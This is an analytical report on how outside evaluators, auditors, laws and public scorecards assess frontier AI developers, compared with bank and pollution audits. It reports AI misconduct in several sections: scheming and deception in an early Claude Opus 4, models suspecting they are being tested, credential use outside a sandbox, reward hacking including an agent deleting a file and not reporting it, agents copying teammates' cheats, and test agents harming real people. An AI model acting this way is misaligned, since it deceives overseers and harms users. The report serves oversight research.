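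AISI's access also depends on the goodwill of developers and the US government, whereas a bank can't skip an examination because a foreign government objects. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that it had not submitted one. An American official said the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure first. Nothing suggests that the companies were avoiding a strict tester, and AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

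AISI's American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it much better access than customers have, providing versions with reduced safeguards or none so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. According to the announcement, the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" and the government's understanding of AI.

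The center is small and has become less open. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the center might gain money and influence. Outsiders will have trouble telling who is right as long as the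 center doesn't publish its safety findings.

An executive order of June 2026 told officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models for 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by September 10. The White House later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By contrast, the definitions behind bank ratings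 are public, though vague.

### Private evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research are the best-known private evaluators. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, particularly AI research. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models. This removes one of the two conflicts of interest in Gujarat, where polluting plants both paid their auditors and chose them. But a developer can still decide whether to let METR evaluate a model and how much access to give it. METR received OpenAI's o3 model about three weeks before its April 2025 release and warned that its testing had been limited. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI shared more information but required its communications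 and legal staff to approve METR's report, a condition METR disclosed when it published. Outsiders can't tell whether the review changed anything important.

Apollo received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the model's release in February 2026. Apollo saw no egregious misbehavior but declined to give a formal assessment because the model's output so often included remarks that it might be in a test. Anthropic reported this in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing, and released the model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a more recent AISI test, in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

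Apollo's decision was honest, and a developer would understandably not want to wait indefinitely for an answer. But a new model has no earlier grade, unlike a bank, which keeps its old grade until its examination is complete. In practice, Apollo's inconclusive result had the same effect on the release as a pass.

The table summarizes the usual terms:

| Assessor | Who decides that it happens | Who pays | Access before release | Who publishes | Form of the verdict |
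|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | The developer, by agreeing | UK government | Varies by agreement | AISI, and developers in system cards | Findings and trends |
| US center | The developer, by agreeing | US government | Often with reduced safeguards; 30 days under the 2026 order | The center, until it stopped in 2026 | Mostly private feedback |
| METR | The developer, by agreeing | Mainly donors | Varies; about three weeks for o3 | METR, sometimes after the developer's review | Measurements and a written judgment |
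| Apollo | The developer, by agreeing | Terms seldom public | Varies; under two weeks for Opus 4.6 | Apollo, and developers in system cards | Findings, occasionally advice |

### Auditors by December 31

A new kind of assessor is about to join them. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a White House accord that includes independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump had asked for "tremendous self-policing". The accord had no dates until early December, when the White House published these:

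| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying |

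Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start work with nothing definite to check the company against. An early start could be useful if the auditor helps improve the standards, but it would then later be judging rules it had helped write.

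The companies will hire their own auditors, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules. The accord could still be an advance, because an auditor who reads internal records can find things that no test of a model would reveal. Much will depend on the companies' contracts with the auditors.

### What the laws require

As enacted, neither of the two main state laws requires developers to undergo outside assessment. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by reporting that it used none.

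California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. But the developer writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and explains why. It is as if each bank wrote its own CRA criteria and examiners could penalize it only for failing to meet them.

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits of large developers from 2030. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have started them in 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act also originally required an annual third-party audit, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that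 brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. It sets up an AI office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks.

The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognized way to show that it meets the binding AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires signatories that build the most capable models to have independent outsiders evaluate those models. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that searched for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

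Both exceptions make sense, because repeating an identical test wastes effort and an incompetent evaluator may be worse than none. But the second could apply often. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, says few organizations can do this work, and the developer judges, at least at first, whether a candidate is qualified.

The European Commission can check that judgment. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. This is the clearest legal route from a bad outside assessment to a penalty, and the Commission can start the process without the developer's consent.

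Some American proposals would instead have the state license private verifiers. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. The original bill offered developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. It stalled that year. Supporters argued that private specialists could keep up with the technology better than a government agency. A developer refused a certificate would have gone without the legal protection, and no current voluntary assessment can impose a similar consequence. But developers would have chosen among competing verifiers, much as banks choose between state and national charters, and regulators would have had to watch for verifiers that attracted clients by being lenient.

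### When an outsider finds a problem

Outside testers do get developers to fix problems. In 2025 the American center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. AISI's testers also found ways around the product's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, because the flaws were specific, the fixes were quick and nobody was asking it to withdraw the product.

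Apollo, an outside evaluator with no legal authority, came closer to giving a failing grade in 2025. It tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and released a later version, saying it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's verdict applied only to the early version, and Anthropic decided for itself that the final one was good enough.

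Governments have also changed how models are released. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. Bloomberg reported that the government had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. These were strong interventions for a supposedly voluntary system. But the reported motive was security, and limiting who may use a powerful model is different from finding that its developer fell below a safety standard. A very careful company with an extremely capable model might face the same limits.

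Developers sometimes hold a model back on their own. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". This is good evidence that a developer can fail its own model, at least when it has others to sell, but not that an outsider could have done so.

It is hard to find a public case in which a developer abandoned a finished model because an outside assessor objected. As with the banks' high pass rates, there are two explanations. Developers may fix problems before they become serious enough to stop a release, or assessors may lack the time and authority to stop one. The first explanation is hard to test because a problem fixed after private feedback may leave no public trace.

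In either case, a customer who hears only that AISI or METR tested a model learns almost nothing about how safe it is. If no model can fail, then *d* and *s* in the earlier formula are both zero, and a "pass" carries no information. The written findings may still be very informative.

### Developers grade themselves

Developers make the judgments that decide most releases. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low", according to Help Net Security, a trade publication. One set of tests behind the rating placed the model in a deliberately weakened enclosure. It used files or credentials from outside the enclosure in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5. These figures are much more informative than the rating. A reader can't tell from "low" how much worse the results would have had to be for a "moderate",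 or whether a "moderate" would have stopped the release.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage the company's work, and called that risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report with access to some non-public material and agreed with the conclusion, although it questioned parts of the reasoning. Such a review, like a second reading of a bank examiner's file, can catch a weak argument. But METR knew Anthropic's conclusion before it began, and it depended on evidence that Anthropic had collected.

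Developers also decide what counts as too dangerous, and several have changed their rules as their models became more capable. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of risks it tracks most closely and said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under its stricter "ASL-3" protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for those protections to exclude some attacks by its own employees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its central promise to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, arguing that a pause would do little good if competitors carried on.

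Not all of these changes are retreats. The first thresholds were guesses about models that did not exist yet, so companies needed to correct them. Anthropic's 2026 policy also added regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases, which was a step toward more scrutiny. But the timing of the changes is uncomfortable, and the developer usually holds the evidence that would show whether a model that passed under the new rule would have failed under the old one. By contrast, when the Federal Reserve relaxed its rating for large banks, it restated the previous year's pass rate under the new rule, so outsiders could compare the two rules.

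### The developers' case for keeping assessment voluntary and confidential

The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessment is the fullest statement of the developers' position. It acknowledges that outsiders can find problems that internal teams miss, but recommends that developers use outside assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and give them only the minimum information necessary. It also says that outside assessment should complement a company's own safety work and never replace it.

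The report divides the work into three types. In the first, outsiders confirm what the developer did by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. In the second, they apply their own methods or attack the model's safeguards. In the third, they provide expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology, and help it design its tests. The third type is useful but is closer to consulting than to inspection. According to the report, the developer's own staff could also run some tests of the second type if they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they check, though they would not be a third party in the usual sense.

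The best argument for this approach is security. Testing a model properly may mean handing over a version with its safeguards removed, and details of those safeguards could help an attacker get past them. Outside testing has already gone wrong. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and by October had tightened its controls enough to resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A law that gave dozens of inexperienced auditors this kind of access to models and their safeguards could create some of the dangers it was meant to prevent.

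The developers also say that the science is too young for fixed requirements. There are no agreed technical standards, results from different assessors are hard to compare, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. A compulsory test might measure the wrong thing and stay in the rules for years. The problem is real, and the banking cases offer some evidence of it, since regulators who disagreed about what good governance meant also disagreed about which banks had it.

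When access is voluntary, a developer can hold back whatever looks worst. It might still share more with a tester who can't punish it, and the American center does receive models without safeguards. But banks give sensitive information, including customers' loan files, to examiners who can punish them.

Confidential assessments are easier to defend than voluntary ones. CAMELS ratings are secret but still give useful warning of bank failures, whereas almost every bank passes its CRA evaluation even though the grades are public. Assessors could keep dangerous details secret and still publish their conclusion, the limits on their access and who approved the text, as METR did with GPT-5. The security arguments don't justify also letting the developer decide whether an assessment takes place or how long it lasts.

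The Forum's report recommends repeating a developer's tests when a result is surprising or close to a threshold, such as when a model only just stays below a dangerous level of ability. This suggests that outsiders matter most in those cases. Large banks' CRA service grades looked most generous at that kind of boundary. But an outsider has to know which tests were borderline to repeat them, and under the current terms it usually depends on the developer for that information.

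## Public scorecards of AI developers

Some groups rate AI developers without needing their permission. They read what the companies publish, or test models that any customer can use, and release the results themselves. The developers don't choose the raters or commission the ratings. A low rating has no legal consequences, so an F has the same legal effect as a pass. Yet these raters give Fs far more freely than bank examiners give failing grades.

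### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute has published four editions since 2024. For the latest edition (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. The experts included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

FLI's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. The indicators cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. The cutoff date for evidence was June 3,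 2026.

The experts graded the domains they knew about, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains. It asked the experts to judge companies against a fixed standard instead of against each other, so in principle every company could have earned an A.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Domains graded F | Answered the survey |
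|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | 0 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | 0 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | 1 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | 3 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | 2 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | 3 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | 4 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | 5 | No |

Of the 54 domain grades, none is an A, six are in the B range, 12 are Cs, 18 are Ds and 18 are Fs. A third are failing grades, compared with 3.55% of CRA grades over three decades. Averaging also makes the overall grades look milder. If an F in any domain meant an F overall, six companies would have failed instead of three. All six got an F for existential safety, where no company did better than a D+.

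The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave AI developers low grades from the start. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post, quotes IEEE Spectrum as reporting that Anthropic ranked first of six companies in the 2024 edition with a C, while the others got a D+ or lower and Meta failed. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reports that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the summer of 2025, when FLI graded seven companies. By December 2025, FLI was grading eight companies, and none failed overall.

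Small changes between editions don't show much. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C but was only 0.02 points below the C+ boundary, and its grade still appears as a C+ in one passage of FLI's report. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points. In 2026 FLI also added one expert to the panel and two indicators, on how companies respond to serious safety incidents and on military uses of AI, so some of the four companies whose grades fell may have faced a slightly harder test.

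### Publishing rates instead of grades

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a scorecard without grades, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1, 2026. It has results from 17 safety tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats by satisfying the scoring system without properly doing the task.

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a case in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

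The table gives the cheating rates for six of the models and shows what would happen if a regulator replaced those rates with a pass mark:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Pass mark at 10% | Pass mark at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | Pass | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% | Fail | Pass |
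| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | Fail | Pass |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Fail | Pass |

If a model could cheat up to 70% of the time and still pass, all 20 models would pass, including two that cheat more often than not, and the regulator could truthfully announce full compliance. A 10% limit would separate the models better, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon would get the same grade, although Neon cheats ten times as often. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would also share a grade, although one cheats more than four times as often as the other. If the regulator allowed no cheating, every model would fail. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, so they would fail too.

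A published rate lets readers choose their own cutoff, but it can suggest more precision than the test provides. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so whether it passed a 5% cutoff would depend largely on chance. An average also hides where the cheating happens. A model could reach 0.8% by cheating in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, which would matter greatly to a customer whose work resembled that scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so readers can check for this.

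The cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports estimates between 0.3% and 37.1% from audits of cybersecurity tests. The audits counted cheating in different ways.

Working conditions also affect how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in a team.

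### Do the grades reward disclosure?

The Future of Life Institute's panel sees mostly what companies choose to publish. The institute's staff acknowledge that they can't independently verify companies' claims or easily tell poor disclosure from poor safety. For example, they couldn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely reveal it. The claims may also be too favorable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, warns that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what they report.

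The survey column in the table above is suspicious in this respect because all five companies that answered finished ahead of the four that didn't, though Z.ai beat Alibaba by only 0.01 points. xAI had answered in earlier editions but skipped this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

Answering may have helped directly, since it gave the panel more evidence and was one of the 37 indicators. But companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it. Reviewers also had other reasons to give xAI a low grade, citing reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children and to "nudify" photos of real people.

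Dropping the information-sharing domain, which rewards disclosure most directly, and averaging the other five letter grades leaves the companies in the same order, except that Alibaba moves just ahead of Z.ai. So that domain isn't driving the ranking. Disclosure still affects the other domains, though, because the panel can't credit a company that publishes nothing.

Having little evidence supports a pass in a bank examination, but on these scorecards it usually leads to a low grade. DeepSeek, for instance, has no published safety framework and got an F in that domain, though it might have good internal practices that outsiders can't see. Putting the burden of proof on the company is reasonable when the possible harm is large, but it means that an F may show only that the company hasn't demonstrated it is careful.

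The panel sometimes considered a company's conduct as well as its documents. It found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. FLI's researchers had learned of this conduct from news reports, which are more likely to exist for a famous American company than for a smaller foreign one.

### Raters with their own interests

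The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns for AI regulation and launched a multimillion-dollar effort to promote it early in 2026. Bad grades help FLI argue for regulation. FLI chose the panel, some of whose members hold strong views on the companies. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published by FLI. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI rules.

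None of this makes the grades wrong. FLI says it picked people for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and experts who study AI risk will have opinions about it. But Thomas had also made up his mind about CRA grades before he regraded the banks, so his results deserved some caution too.

One indicator mixes safety with politics. Companies can get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company could be careful with its models and still oppose the ban. The indicator probably affects the grades only slightly, but outsiders can't calculate how much because each expert chose the weights.

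The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps the experts' individual grades confidential. This protects the experts from pressure, but it also hides how much they disagreed. If four gave a company a D and three gave it a B, readers should know that. FLI could publish the spread of grades without names.

Gray Swan has a commercial conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, some of which might prefer a tester that ranks them well. According to Faisal, it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee, according to his Datadog speaker profile, *Zico Kolter*. OpenAI developed the four models with the lowest cheating rates.

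Other results count against this appearance of favoritism. Google's models did best at resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers, with Gemini 4 Argon following them 2.3% of the time. Nvidia, which is developing 12 more tests with Gray Swan, did worst, and attackers given 15 tries succeeded against one of its models 94.3% of the time. These figures come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian republication of a TechCrunch article.

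Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. This makes the results harder to game, but outsiders can't repeat the test to check for bias. A second testing company with access to the questions could rerun a random sample, much as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

Several other groups rank developers. SaferAI, a nonprofit, grades their published safety frameworks. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, which compared what companies were doing to prevent catastrophes, and a Stanford center scored developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Similar verdicts from separate raters would offer some protection against one group's bias. But FLI took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, and used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, so agreement among FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch would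 be weaker evidence than it appears.

### Little sign that the grades change conduct

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody". In the two-page summary of the latest edition, the institute states more frankly that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards.

Companies have mostly replied in general terms. After the December 2025 grades, Google DeepMind said it would keep innovating on safety as its models improved, and OpenAI said it tested its models "rigorously", according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". None of these replies disputed a particular grade.

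Meta is the strongest example of a company that may have improved under pressure from the index. It rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But new laws in Europe and some American states were also pushing companies to publish more, and the index offers no way to separate their effect from its own.

Meanwhile, the top four companies all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as an erosion of the voluntary system before governments have built a replacement. The index didn't stop the companies from retreating, though they might have retreated further without it. Anthropic kept its C+ despite the retreat, although one reviewer thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

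### Harsh grades can be wrong too

The scorecards show that raters will give plenty of low grades when doing so causes them little trouble. FLI's experts don't face the pressures that Thomas blamed for lenient bank grades, since they don't have to defend an F to the company's managers and companies have no formal appeal. Readers also want to compare companies, as investors do with credit ratings, which encourages raters to spread the grades out.

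But the index differs from a bank examination in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of independence. For example, its grades carry no legal force. If an F could block a model's release, companies would fight it much harder, and the experts might want better evidence before giving one.

A high failure rate needs checking as much as a high pass rate. On existential safety, the panel gave six Fs and three Ds. These grades barely distinguish the companies, but they could still be correct if no company has a credible plan.

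Gray Swan measures how models behave and FLI mostly grades companies' practices, so comparing the two scorecards gives a rough check on FLI's index. Anthropic and OpenAI lead FLI's ranking, and their models have the seven lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's scorecard. xAI does badly on both. This agreement mildly supports the index, though it involves few companies.

Google fits less well. FLI gave Google DeepMind a single grade, a C, but Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The company's grade would not help a customer choose between those two models.

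## What the cases have in common and what they predict for AI audits

The cases differ in almost every feature that might explain a high pass rate:

| Case | Who chooses the rater | Who pays | Grades | If the firm or person fails | Results public | Second check | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA grades | Regulator, though banks can change regulator | Regulator, in some cases from bank fees | 4 | Limits on mergers and branches | Yes | Internal review | 96% (1990–2021) |
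| CAMELS in state and federal turns | Fixed schedule | Banks for state examinations, agencies for federal ones | 5 | Limits on expansion, higher insurance charges | No | The other supervisor, at the next turn | Not published |
| Federal Reserve's large-bank rating | Regulator | Regulator | 3 parts, graded separately | Limits on expansion | Totals only | Internal review | Under half from 2021, about 80% in 2026 |
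| Teachers in 24 states | School district | School district | 3 to 5 | Extra observations, possible dismissal | Totals only | Rare | About 97% (median state) |
| Gujarat, old rules | Plant | Plant | Within or over a limit | Closure, mainly for extreme pollution | No | Almost none | 84.5% of readings |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | Central fund | Within or over a limit | The same | No | 20% of readings | 66.9% of readings |
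| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute | A+ to F | Bad publicity | Yes | None | 6 of 9 companies |
| Outside tests of frontier AI models | Developer, by agreeing | Governments, donors, sometimes developers | Usually none | Usually nothing | In part | Rare | No pass mark |

The percentages in the last column aren't strictly comparable, because some count firms, some count people and some count single measurements. But high pass rates occur whether results are public or confidential, and whether or not the firm pays the rater, so neither factor alone can explain them all.

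### Ranking the causes

The most common pattern in these cases is that giving a low grade makes trouble for the rater. Bank examiners have to argue with managers, principals have to do extra observations and paperwork, and Gujarat's auditors could lose a client. Low grades are much more common when they cause the rater little trouble. Examiners failed 17.5% of large banks on the investment part of the CRA test, which seldom decided the overall grade, and a third of the domain grades given by the AI Safety Index's experts were Fs.

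This cause is also the easiest to find, because almost any low grade makes trouble for someone. No study in the table varied that trouble while keeping everything else the same. The best evidence comes from the northeastern school district, where evaluators privately judged 27% of teachers below standard but gave low grades to 7%.

The explanation that clients choose and pay their raters has the strongest experimental support, because Gujarat is the only randomized experiment here, although it tested several changes at once. It can't be the general explanation, because banks don't hire their CRA examiners and 96% still pass. Being chosen and paid by the client may be just one especially strong reason for a rater to avoid giving low grades.

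Of the explanations for lenient grading, concern for the local economy has the best non-experimental evidence. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the possible reasons for state examiners' leniency into "control" (protecting local jobs and lending), "confusion" (lacking skill or money) and "corruption" (serving the banks). A one-standard-deviation difference in unemployment affected the gap between state and federal grades about twice as much as a one-standard-deviation difference in examiner quality, and about five times as much as one in training budgets.

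The gap was also smaller at publicly traded banks than at private ones. This may be because private banks have more local owners, whom a state would want to protect, or because share prices and credit ratings help weaker examiners recognize trouble at publicly traded banks.

In the same study, job offers explain little of the leniency. States where more examiners later moved into finance were stricter, although that may partly reflect the examiners' skill.

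A coarse rating scale hides differences among those who pass more than it causes raters to pass nearly everyone. When schools added more grades, the ratings showed differences among passing teachers, but principals still rarely gave the lowest grade.

Periods of strict rating end mostly because officials rewrite the rules. The Federal Reserve relaxed its large-bank rating after more than half of the banks had failed it, and New Mexico weakened its teacher evaluations after years of protest, though critics had reasonable complaints about both systems.

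### What is different about AI

Frontier AI has very few developers. Six companies signed the White House accord on outside audits, so an auditor that offends one of them loses a sixth of that market, which encourages leniency. Reporters and investors watch each company closely, which may deter the crudest favoritism. But outsiders would learn little from a pass rate based on six companies, because a change in one company's result moves it by 17 percentage points.

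The lack of a settled standard probably also inflates ratings. When Thomas regraded CRA examinations, he found the least inflation on the one test with fixed cutoffs. Agarwal and colleagues raise the possibility that vague rules and inexperienced examiners could make ratings too harsh as well as too lenient, but the states with less experienced examiners were more lenient, possibly because examiners can't report problems they don't recognize.

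AI auditors also have little loss history to learn from. Bank supervisors can compare old grades with later failures, while an AI auditor usually can't prove that a weakness has led to disasters elsewhere. The auditor also has less reason to fear blame for a false pass if disasters have been rare. Both problems encourage lenient grades until a serious accident, after which grades would probably become harsher.

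Frequent releases make assessors less likely to find reasons to fail a model, but also make a failing grade less harmful to the developer. An assessor with two or three weeks has less time to find problems than an auditor with months, while a developer whose model fails can repair it and try again soon. Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 was easier to accept because a later version was coming. Assessors should therefore be more willing to reject early versions than finished ones.

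A tester that depends on a developer for access has a reason to be lenient even when the developer doesn't pay it, since the developer can stop inviting testers that embarrass it. A public authority with a legal right to enter doesn't have this problem.

Finally, governments want their national AI companies to succeed, much as states want their local banks to keep lending. That tends to make audits more lenient toward domestic developers and perhaps harsher toward foreign ones. If the British and American testing bodies both published findings on the same models, outsiders could look for this bias as economists did when they compared state and federal bank examiners.

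Having several overseers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a lenient regulator can weaken a stricter one's control when both supervise the same firm. Their example is Washington Mutual, a $300 billion savings bank that failed in 2008. A congressional investigation attributed the failure largely to delayed action, which it traced to inconsistent oversight by the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC.

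### Five predictions

The probabilities below are rough judgments, as there is no formula for getting from bank examinations to AI audits.

| Prediction | Deadline | What would count against it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor hired under the White House accord publishes an overall conclusion that its client fell short | End of 2027 | One such conclusion | 90% |
| The first official body to publish grades for at least five developers fails 20% or more in its first round, and less than half that share in its third | End of 2031 | A mild first round, or a failure rate that holds up | 50% |
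| Most published audit reports on frontier developers recommend improvements without finding that the developer broke a rule or commitment | End of 2028 | Half or more of the reports find a breach | 80% |
| At least two frontier developers loosen a safety threshold within six months of a model reaching it | End of 2028 | Models reach thresholds at several companies, and at most one company loosens its own | 75% |
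| The first independent re-check of a set of AI audits finds at least twice as many failures as the original auditors did | End of 2029 | The re-check finds fewer than that | 75% |

Some of these predictions may never get a fair test. The first should count as undecided if fewer than three of the accord's auditors publish any conclusion by the end of 2027. The second should count as undecided if no official body publishes grades, and the fifth if nobody re-checks the audits.

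The first two predictions differ because they concern different raters. CRA examiners were strictest in the first years of published grades, whereas nothing suggests that the auditors hired by Gujarat's plants ever had a strict period. The second prediction gets only 50% because the CRA's strict years began more than a decade after the law passed. Congress was complaining about lenient grades at the time, and this public criticism may have mattered more than the novelty of the system. The AI Safety Index also hasn't become more lenient overall across four editions, though its raters face much less pressure than an official body would.

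A falling failure rate could also mean that developers had improved. To find out, someone would have to re-grade files from the first and third rounds together, without knowing which round each came from.

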